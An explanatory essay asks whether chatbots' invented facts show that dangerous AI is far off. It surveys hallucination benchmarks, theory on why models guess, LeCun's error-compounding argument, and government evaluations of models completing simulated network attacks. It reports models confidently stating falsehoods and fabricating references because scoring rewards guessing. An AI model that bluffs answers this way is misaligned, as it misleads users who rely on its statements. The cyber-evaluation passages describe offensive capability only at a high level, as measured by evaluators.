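# How long from error-prone chatbots to dangerous AI, and why forecasters disagree

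## What is being forecast, and what would count as an answer?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters publish timelines, and governments and investors plan around them. The forecast dates range from 2027 to the second half of the century. The subject reached a wide public after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose. ChatGPT also made things up, which gave people a reason to doubt the early dates.

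Many people noticed this when they asked ChatGPT about themselves. The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford (2023) posted his result in *My (hilariously inaccurate) biography according to ChatGPT*. It was a smooth account of degrees, university posts and books that he found very plausible and mainly untrue. Saunders (2023), in *This is who ChatGPT thinks I am*, checked a similar biography and counted 9 correct claims and 12 incorrect ones, including a career presenting shows on BBC Radio Scotland. ChatGPT repeatedly credited a Prospect columnist who holds only a bachelor's degree with a master's from Harvard, and sometimes a doctorate from MIT. For friends who tried the same experiment, it invented Nobel prizes in computer science, a field that has none, or a spouse and two children. A few of the glowing biographies ended with the subject's untimely death.

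Researchers call it a hallucination when a model presents a falsehood as fact, and newer models still do this. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) had models from late 2025 draft most of a report for the research organisation RAND, and the drafts occasionally cited papers that did not exist.

### The argument from error

From experiences like these many readers drew a conclusion about dates. A system that cannot get a living person's degrees right, they reasoned, cannot be within ten years of endangering the world. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

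1. Chatbots state falsehoods about simple, checkable matters, and state them as fluently as truths.
2. The cause lies in the design. A chatbot has learned which words go together, and nothing in it connects the words to the world.
3. A system without that connection does not understand anything, and the abilities that would make AI dangerous need understanding.
4. Bigger versions of the same design will keep the fault, so dangerous AI has to wait for an invention that nobody has yet made.
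5. An invention of that size will take more than ten years.
6. So AI will not become dangerous within ten years.

Well-known sceptics supplied most of these steps in 2023. In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that the models cannot reason and have no model of the world, only correlations between words. He also warned against mistaking performance for competence, because we can't infer from a program's good answer that it can do related things, as we can with a person. He supported his case with OpenAI's own admission that GPT-4, released that March, tended to make up facts, often more convincingly than earlier models had.

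The philosopher Michael Huemer gives a version of step 3 in *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* He imagines a person in a room with a book of 175 billion numbers. A slip of paper covered in numbers comes through the wall, the person multiplies and adds for a million years, and another slip goes out. The slips encode a question and a chatbot's reply, neither of which the person understands. Huemer sees no reason to think a computer doing the same sums understands any more. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes closest to step 4 in *GPT-5 and irrational exuberance*. He expected GPT-5 to have the same kinds of flaws as GPT-4, and thought language models would be at most a tiny part of the "as-yet-uninvented technology" that might one day revolutionise science.

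These essays give the least support to the ten years in step 5. Brooks wrote only that super-powerful AI was not around the corner, and Marcus only that an immediate leap to it "is one worry we can postpone". Huemer cites failed forecasts, such as the 1958 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. These are a reason to distrust early dates, but they don't establish a later one. Brooks also wondered whether decades of watching AI hype fail had led to undervaluing the latest case. The argument was still circulating in October 2025, when Hastings-Woodhouse's guide *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* put silly errors first among the points that sceptics raise.

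### How developers build a chatbot

Step 2 is a claim about how language models are designed. The numbers in Huemer's book are a model's parameters, and training sets their values. A developer collects billions of documents, mostly from the web. A program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that could come next. The program then compares this prediction with the actual next word and adjusts each parameter very slightly to make that word more likely. After enough repetitions, the predictions reflect grammar, style and many facts, since all of these help to predict text. To answer a question, the model treats the question as the start of a document, picks one of the likely next words with a little randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

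In that sense, a chatbot "just predicts the next word". Dron, a professor whose life story ChatGPT had also made up, explains the process in similar terms in Athabasca University's *ChatGPT doesn’t always get it right*, but cautions that it is far more complex and interesting than the phrase suggests.

Developers have since added a good deal to it, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The model now learns to get results rather than only to resemble existing text. The method works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can easily check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass tests. Most tasks in life can't be checked this way. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord says in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines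 go wrong* (2026), that an AI would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned by this method to run one at a profit.

Reinforcement learning also taught models to write out their working at length before they answer. The resulting "reasoning models", such as OpenAI's o1, improved most in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Developers also added search, in which a program fetches web pages and puts them into the model's input, so that an answer can draw on those pages as well as on the model's parameters. The model can still misread them. In Marcus's example from 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot accused a lawyer of sexual harassment on the basis of an op-ed that reported the opposite. Finally, developers turned models into agents by letting them issue commands. The model writes an instruction to run some code or open a file, other software carries it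 out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

Brooks had predicted that any originality would have to come from "some other sort of engine" attached to the language model. Sceptics and their opponents now disagree about whether reinforcement learning and tools count as such an engine, and therefore as part of the missing invention in step 4.

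As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems can complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a working day or longer. AI has also settled famous open problems in mathematics, including Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which Ord and Wiblin discuss. The strongest systems still get plain facts wrong, and Ord expects at least one blatant error per hour of conversation.

### What a timeline is

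People usually quote a timeline as a year, but a careful forecaster has in mind a probability distribution, which gives the chance that the event happens in each year and the chance that it never happens. Suppose that in December 2026 two forecasters, A and B, write down how likely a certain kind of AI is to exist by the end of various years. The figures are only illustrative.

| | By 2029 | By 2032 | By 2036 | By 2040 | By 2050 | Later or never |
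|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 87% | 13% |
| B | 12% | 24% | 38% | 50% | 68% | 32% |

The median is the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance, which is 2032 for A and 2040 for B. The medians are eight years apart, but the forecasts overlap. B gives the event about a one in eight chance of happening in the next three years, which is a lot if the event is dangerous, and more than a one in three chance in the next ten. A gives it less than a 50% chance of happening by 2029 and a 13% chance of happening after 2050. The parts of a distribution far from its median are called its tails. The right-hand tail is long in both forecasts because there are many more ways for a technology to be late than to be early.

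Three quiet years would be only weak evidence for B over A. A gave a quiet three years a 70% chance and B gave it 88%, so an observer who began with equal trust in both would move only to about 56% in favour of B. A's median would also move later. A had put 30 points of probability on dangerous AI arriving in those years. With those points gone, the remaining 70 split evenly at the 65% mark of the original forecast, which A's row reaches early in 2037. A could therefore announce a date more than four years later than before, having learned only that dangerous AI had not yet arrived.

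Two real forecasts are much like this pair. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, Ord sets out the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval (the range that leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability) runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. He still gives a 10% chance of arrival within three years and about a 20% chance within five.

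Ord thinks a good part of the public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. One side says that AI could transform the world in a few years, the other that ten or twenty years is likelier, and on Ord's distribution both are right. When a forecast is given as a single year, such as 2030, most people also treat it as a deadline and may wrongly conclude that the forecast failed once the year has passed. Kokotajlo's median was once 2027, but by the time he and his coauthors were writing *AI 2027*, that year had become an illustrative early case. Much of the press still reported it as a precise prediction.

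Kokotajlo and Ord are forecasting different things, so the eight years between their dates are not an exact measure of how much they disagree. Ord's date is for AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were bad and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

### Four targets

Forecasts that sound alike often concern different events. The narrowest event is the arrival of one dangerous capability, which could cause large-scale harm if someone misused it or nobody controlled it. Examples include breaking into defended computer networks unaided and helping with biological weapons. Marcus's worry about Bing was different, because there the harm came from a system "too stupid" to check what it wrote.

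Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a much broader idea. It means AI that matches or beats skilled people at most mental work. Definitions vary, and Sarma and colleagues list eight families of them. Some compare the machine with a typical worker in most professions, others with the best experts at nearly everything. Even a definition written as a test can fail to measure what it is meant to. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out two problems with the one used by the forecasting site Metaculus. It includes general robotic skill, which an AI could lack while doing any job that people do from home, and it doesn't test for long projects or new scientific ideas. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can sensibly plan for from below, though once inside they may not agree on when they entered it.

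Full automation of work requires even more, because people may keep doing a job after machines can do every task in it. Customers may prefer a human priest, or nobody may have reorganised the firm. Researchers seem to think the difference is large. In a 2023 survey, their median date for the automation of all labour was 69 years later than their median date for machines that outperform people at every task. 80,000 Hours finds a gap that size hard to justify, because occupations are only bundles of tasks.

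Other forecasts concern large effects on society, such as a visible change in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. These depend on how widely and how fast people use the technology. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when its effects show up at scale. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag may be shorter for AI, but some lag is likely. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

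A system can reach the first of these targets and none of the others. For example, an unreleased model might be able to find an unknown flaw in a well-run company's network and break in without help, because its developer trained it on thousands of practice networks where a program could check at once whether an attack had worked. The same model might still get facts wrong about the lives of minor philosophers and be unable to keep a café in business. It would not be AGI, and it would have replaced no one and had no effect on economic statistics, yet anyone who stole it could do serious damage the same day. This case fits Brooks's point that a program's competence may be extraordinarily narrow. Sarma and colleagues also expect that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI, however it is defined, and note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all tied their strictest safety rules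 to particular abilities for that reason.

According to the conclusion in step 6, which concerns this first target, no developer will have such a model by December 2036. To answer that claim, a forecaster would have to name the ability and a test for it, decide whether a secret system inside one company counts, and give a probability for that date. A forecast that AGI is decades away answers a different question, even if it is true.

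## Why do chatbots invent facts about people, and do they still?

According to step 2 of the argument from error, chatbots make false statements because of their design, and according to step 4, bigger models will keep making them. Researchers can check both claims, but they need counts of false statements rather than anecdotes about invented degrees.

### Counting the errors in a biography

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, measured the factual accuracy of AI-written biographies. They asked three AI systems to write a biography of each of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Because a single sentence often mixes truth and falsehood, they split the biographies into short statements with one piece of information each, about 35 per biography in ChatGPT's case. Freelance fact-checkers compared each statement with the English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, unsupported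 or irrelevant. A system's FActScore is the average share of supported statements in its biographies, excluding any it declines to write.

ChatGPT scored 58%. InstructGPT, another OpenAI model of the period, scored 42.5%, and Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers, scored 71.5%. About a third of ChatGPT's statements had no support, and another tenth were irrelevant, mostly because they built on an earlier unsupported claim. For example, if a model wrongly says that an actress appeared in a television series, its next statement about the series has nothing to do with her.

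ChatGPT's accuracy varied widely with how well known the person was. About 80% of its statements about the best-known people had support, compared with only 16% for the most obscure. Saunders's biography, with 9 correct claims out of 21, falls between the two. Accuracy also dropped from the beginning of a biography to the end. Min and colleagues think this is because the facts that usually come first, such as nationality and profession, are also the most common in training text, and because early mistakes lead to later ones.

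The method can count true statements as unsupported because Wikipedia leaves things out. When Min and colleagues checked 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported statements about little-known people against the whole web, they found support for 3. The score also ignores refusals, so it can't show whether a model has more knowledge or just answers less. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies and InstructGPT almost none. In an automated rerun with 500 other people, GPT-4 was about as accurate per statement as ChatGPT, but it declined less often and its average biography contained 61 statements, compared with 37 for ChatGPT.

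### Why a model can't tell a true birthday from a false one

The increase in errors from famous to obscure people fits the explanation that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) gave two years later in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

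A model can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns that recur in every document, but birthdays follow no pattern. The true date and the 364 false ones make equally fluent sentences, and a person's name gives no clue to which is right, so the model can learn the date only if the training text contains it, preferably many times. Einstein's birthday is on many web pages, while a minor academic's may be in one obituary or nowhere.

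Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model should get such facts wrong using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 sightings, and 200 of them are of species that appear in the log only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%, because the species seen once indicate how many remain unseen. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in a training collection appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays that a model will later have to supply were probably never in the collection. A model that gives dates as readily as its training documents do will get at least about that share wrong.

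This is a special case of a more general result, which compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible falsehoods picked at random, and sort them by the model's own probabilities: anything above a certain threshold counts as true. Let *m* be the share of statements that this test misjudges. Then, for what the model writes itself,

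error rate ≥ 2*m* − *v*/*e* − *δ*

Here *v*/*e* is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones. For a birthday this is 2/364, since "I don't know" also counts as valid. The last term, *δ*, is small if the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that the probabilities it gives statements match how often such statements occur. When a model can't separate true birthdays from false ones, the test does no better than a coin toss, so *m* is close to a half and nearly every date the model writes is wrong. Kalai and Vempala had proved a narrower version, without the option of saying "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

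The proof doesn't depend on next-word prediction or any particular kind of network, which weakens step 2. The errors arise because the training text contains too little evidence about the fact in question, and a different design trained on the same text would face the same shortage. The result also applies only to base models, which have had only their initial training on text. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a list of questions and answers and a calculator, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else.

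Other false answers have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got 1. Longer reasoning fixes that kind of mistake because the question contains everything needed to answer it, but it can't recover a birthday the model never learned.

### Why models guess anyway

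After this first stage, developers could train a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information. Kalai and colleagues think developers do too little of this because of how benchmarks are scored. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

Tests usually give a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing has an expected score of 0.3, so it is better than admitting ignorance. Guessing would still be better if the chance were 3%. If the test also deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guess with a 30% chance would have an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and "I don't know", which would still score 0, would be the better choice.

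Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmark questions include a confidence threshold *t* and that each error lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A threshold of 50% gives the one-point penalty, and a threshold of 90% gives a nine-point penalty, which lowers the expected score of the 30% guess to 0.3 − 6.3 = −6. Under this rule, a guess has a positive expected score only if its chance of being right is greater than *t*.

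The effect on a leaderboard can be large. If two models each know 60 answers out of 100 and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40, the one that always guesses can expect 72 correct answers, while the one that abstains when it doesn't know gets 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesser's 28 expected errors lower its score to 44, and the other model still scores 60.

This argument is based on incentives, not an experiment, but results from OpenAI give it some support. The company tested two small reasoning models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined about 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined about half. The models seem to have about the same factual knowledge, but the newer one guesses far less often when it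 lacks the answer. On a benchmark that counts only correct answers, it would score slightly lower than the older model.

### Biographies since 2023

For the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reran the FActScore biographies with a different grader. OpenAI's model o3 listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them on the web. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* charts the results for models that had to answer from memory. Newer models were not always more accurate. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that doesn't reason at length, got 5.6% of its claims wrong. The error rate was much higher for two reasoning models from early 2025, at about 24% for o3 and 38% for o4-mini, and then fell to under 4% for gpt-5-thinking.

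These error rates aren't comparable with ChatGPT's 58% from 2023, because the new grader could use the whole web and was itself a language model. Human graders don't always agree either. In *Truth in Contrast* (October 2026), two people with web access agreed on 88% of 109 claims from English biographies, and the paper's automatic grader matched the human verdicts 76% of the time. Gaps of a few points between models may therefore mean little, but grader disagreement can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 38% and 4%.

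The subject of a biography can grade it with near certainty. For *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at the Swedish university KTH, sent the request "biography of Martin Monperrus" to a range of models between April 2025 and February 2026 and counted the false statements in the replies. He writes of 29 models, though his full table has 33 entries. Thirteen entries show no errors, including those for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4 made 7 errors, Grok 4 made 9 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b made at least 10. The errors across various models included the wrong university for his doctorate, a major European research grant he had not received, an age three years too high and, from Grok 4, a made-up interest in photography.

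Newer models weren't reliably better here either. GPT-5 made no errors, GPT-5.1 made two a few months later, and GPT-5.2 again made none. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash made none, and its much later Gemini 3 Pro made four. Some of the difference may come from reply length, since the shortest, from GPT-5-nano, had no errors and the longest, from gpt-oss-20b, had the most. One Qwen model gave no biography and replied only that there is no widely recognised figure of that name, which Monperrus accepts as true.

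A test with one person and one reply per model can't rank models precisely. It may also overstate their accuracy, because Monperrus, a researcher with many publications and no known namesake, is probably an easier subject than most people. He considers himself representative of average individuals because he isn't widely known.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026) compares methods for reducing such errors and again links length to errors. Every method that produced long biographies left some with many unsupported claims, while a method that produced one-word answers never left more than one unsupported claim in an answer. The paper also shows how padding can raise a factuality score. In a sample answer about Alexandre Hohagen, the model explained the Greek origin of the first name and the German origin of the surname, then said it had no specific information about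 the person. The answer scored 0.75 for factuality and 0 for relevance.

Chatbots still invent facts about people, but the best models do it much less than ChatGPT did in 2023. Models have more trouble with scholarly references, many of which also appear only rarely in training text. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked each model to supply the missing reference for each of 69 biomedical passages. Overall, 55% of the responses cited papers that the researchers could not find in any index. Among the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35%, and only 32% of their responses were correct in every detail.

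### What search changes

A model that can look up a fact doesn't need to have memorised it, so search should help most where there is little training text. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, on the same biographies, web access cut the share of wrong claims from 38% to 5% for o4-mini, from 24% to 6% for o3, and from just under 4% to 1% for gpt-5-thinking. The weakest model, o4-mini, improved the most and did about as well as o3 when both could search.

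A model can still misread the pages it finds, as Perplexity did in 2023. It could have earned a perfect FActScore by copying from the right Wikipedia article, but it turned a baseball player's "Pitcher of the Week" award into "Pitcher of the Year". Its accuracy also fell by half between the best-known people and the most obscure. Min and colleagues found citations on 36% of its supported sentences and 38% of its unsupported ones, so the citations didn't help readers tell which sentences to trust.

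In more recent tests, chatbots still hallucinate often even when they can search the web. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of difficult conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, reports that web search cut the average hallucination rate from 60% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 54% to 38% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.2. Nearly all of Claude's improvement came on research questions and medical guidelines. Its rate on programming questions rose slightly, from 26% to 29%, and GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases didn't improve.

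People mostly ask chatbots easier questions than this. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, on prompts typical of real use, about 5% of gpt-5-thinking's answers contained at least one major factual error, compared with 22% of o3's. Someone who asks gpt-5-thinking twenty questions a day would still get about one answer with a major error.

### Measuring knowledge and guessing separately

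A biography score reflects both how much a model knows and how readily it answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately. The benchmark, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 difficult short-answer questions on subjects from law and health to software. The models get no search tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

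The benchmark has three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, with the rest being abstentions and a few partly correct answers. The index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

Any two of these measures give the third. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current edition, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best index, 67. The difference between them is the share of wrong answers, 12%, which leaves 9% of questions on which the model abstained or was partly right. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 out of 21, or about 57% (rounding in the published figures could put it anywhere from 51% to 63%). So even the most accurate model,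 when it doesn't answer correctly, gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains or is partly right.

The table compares it with some earlier models. Some of the figures are published, and the others are calculated from them in the same way. The first four rows use the original questions. The last row uses an edition without the questions that had become too easy, and removing those lowered most models' scores.

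| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, current edition | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

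GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model, but had a lower index because it guessed so often. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, so a program that abstained from every question would have come fourth.

A model with almost no factual knowledge can easily get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, which is small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate on the benchmark in September 2026, at 1%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a much more capable model, has the lowest rate in the current edition, at 4%, so it answers fewer than 4% of all the questions wrongly. Its index is below those of the three leading entries, which means it answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 is the better choice for getting as many correct answers as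 possible, but someone who can't check the answers might prefer Gemini 4 Carbon.

Chatbots' factual accuracy has risen quickly over the past year. The best accuracy on the original questions was 39% in November 2025. Artificial Analysis then recorded 56% for Gemini 3 Pro, and by September 2026 its *AA-Omniscience* listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 67%. Guessing showed no similar trend. Fable 5.1 answered almost twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.1 Opus had, but its hallucination rate was about 73%, up from 48%. Part of that increase may be because the questions a stronger model still misses are harder and may lead to more confident mistakes.

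Step 4 has so far held up only in part. Each new generation of models still makes these errors, but the best model now makes far fewer, and developers have achieved this without the kind of invention the argument calls for. How much a model knows and how often it guesses follow separate trends. Larger models tend to know more, but the rate of guessing depends heavily on what developers reward, and two models that know the same amount can guess at very different rates. A blatant falsehood in a biography may reflect a lack of knowledge or a tendency to guess, so such errors are a poor measure of how much a model knows, regardless of whether they bear on danger.

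## Do such errors show that dangerous capability is far off?

A sceptic who concludes from invented biographies that dangerous AI is more than ten years away must assume three things: that factual errors are a good guide to a model's other abilities, that dangerous acts require a system that rarely makes mistakes at anything, and that eliminating the mistakes depends on an invention nobody has made yet.

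Even people who think AI could be catastrophic may not think today's chatbots are the danger. In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, Soares and Yudkowsky answer "No" and say they worry about forthcoming advances, although they want an aggressive international response now. The dispute is therefore about what today's errors imply about future models.

### Facts and skills

In people, memory, care and skill tend to go together, so an employer would reasonably doubt the other work of a job applicant who got simple facts wrong and never noticed. In a language model, they have partly separate sources. Obscure facts come from the training text, and much of the programming skill comes from reinforcement learning, so a developer can make a model a better programmer without teaching it any more facts.

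For example, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 had about four times the error rate of its 2024 model GPT-4o on biographies, yet it was much better at programming. Ranking the two by their accuracy on biographies would have given the wrong order for programming ability.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the opposite profile. It did far better than earlier models on the AA-Omniscience factual test but scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a simulated cyberattack from start to finish. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists that score beside 36.7% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026. Gemini's results show that a model can lead on a factual test and still be useless at a particular dangerous task. They aren't evidence of a trade-off between knowledge and hacking, because other models of its generation may have done no better on CyScenarioBench.

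The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has seen the same unevenness within cybersecurity. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI's warning that AI struggles with some tasks people do quickly but easily completes others they find hard.

The two kinds of ability are somewhat related, since newer and larger models have tended to improve at both. A factual score is therefore some evidence of a model's generation but poor evidence about any one skill. Gary Marcus doesn't rely on the premise that such errors rule out danger. He wrote "AI doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm!" in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, just before remarking that ChatGPT can't reliably run a timer.

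### Why errors might compound

A better argument from error to safety comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on modern neural networks. Chatbots are "autoregressive", which means that each token (a word or fragment of a word) they write becomes part of the input for the next. Let *e* be the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then, for an answer of *n* tokens,

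P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

At 99% reliability per step, 100 steps all succeed about 37% of the time, and 500 steps all succeed less than 1% of the time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that an answer's chance of being right falls to a half after about 70 tokens if the error rate per token is 1%, and after about 700 if it is 0.1%.

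LeCun concluded that language models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc.", according to slides from a New York University seminar that PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes. In posts on X, which a Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces, he accepts that training can make *e* smaller but says that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely" without giving up autoregressive generation. His argument is the best available support for the premise about a missing invention, because it traces the errors to the way nearly all chatbots produce text.

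Marcus's main objection is that language models lack a dependable world model, an internal picture of what exists, what state those things are in and how they would respond to a change. This would explain failures like the one with the timer, since running a timer means keeping track of something that changes while nobody is typing.

In a discussion published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun describes how a system with such a model could predict the effects of interventions and so work backwards from a desired result, such as a compound with a certain chemical property, to the steps that would produce it. Without such a model, a system has no good way to foresee where its own actions will lead. If it also makes mistakes at a steady rate, a hundred-step plan to do harm should usually fail.

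### What a checker does to the arithmetic

LeCun's formula is algebraically correct, but Miranda points out that it describes a real system only if *e* is the same at every step, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. Sawtell-Rickson notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025) that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked in reply whether a model's training might pull it back towards the truth after an error.

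The assumption that errors are permanent matters most for agents. Few programs would work if programmers couldn't correct their mistakes. Programmers run the code, read the error message and fix the line, and an AI agent can do the same. Suppose a model gets 1% of its steps wrong, but a test catches nine out of ten of those errors and the model then corrects them. Only 0.1% of steps end in a lasting error, so the chance of getting through 100 steps without one rises from 37% to 90%.

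Even a method that usually fails can be useful with a good enough checker. If a method works one time in ten, the chance that 20 independent tries all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so at least one succeeds about 88% of the time. The table extends this to a job of 100 steps, with a perfect checker that signals after each try whether the model should move on.

| Success rate of one try | Checker | Tries allowed per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
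|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | None | 1 | 90% |
| 10% | Perfect | 20 | 0.0002% |
| 10% | Perfect | 50 | 60% |
| 10% | Perfect | 100 | 99.7% |

Twenty tries per step are far too few for a long job, because a 12% chance of getting stuck at each step also compounds. But with up to 100 tries per step, a method that fails nine times out of ten and checks each result is more likely to finish a 100-step job than one that works 99 times out of 100 and never checks. It needs about 1,000 tries in all instead of 100, and for software a try can cost a few cents.

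These figures depend on three conditions that many tasks don't meet. First, the tries have to be independent. If "one time in ten" means that the model can always do a tenth of such tasks and never the rest, retrying doesn't help. Second, the checker has to be accurate. If it wrongly passes 5% of failed tries, then in 1,000 tries it would pass the 100 good ones and 45 bad ones, so 31% of the results it accepted would be wrong. Third, a failed try has to be harmless to whoever is making it.

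Verifiable tasks, such as formal proofs and code with tests, often meet all of these conditions, and the model loses nothing by starting again. Open-ended tasks often have no equivalent check. A model can write twenty business plans, but it has to choose one using the same judgement that produced the bad ones.

Assessments of current models show this split. *Monday AI Radar 21* reports that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks AI can already do easily checked programming tasks that would take a person months or more. The newsletter describes progress on checking more complex work as the open question.

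### Tests on simulated networks

Hacking a computer network is harmful and largely verifiable, because the attacker usually learns at once whether an attempt has worked. AISI measures models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model gets a goal and must work out how to reach it.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' exercises.

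Errors still compounded in these runs. If all 32 steps had been equally hard, finishing three times in ten would correspond to a success rate of about 96% per step, so most attempts failed even though each step was likely to succeed. Extra computation helped, as would be expected if models can recover from mistakes. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven earlier models on AISI's ranges, found that multiplying the computing budget by a given factor brought a similar gain each time, with no sign of levelling off.

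Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60% on HalluHard without web search. Opus 4.6, released three months later, could get halfway through a 20-hour network attack. These results come from different models and from tests that count errors differently, so they can't be compared directly, but the second would have been hard to predict from the first.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in June. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The benchmarks mostly measure exploitation, turning a known flaw into a working attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that both models also exceeded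 AISI's own trend for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding unknown flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and reported four that weren't real.

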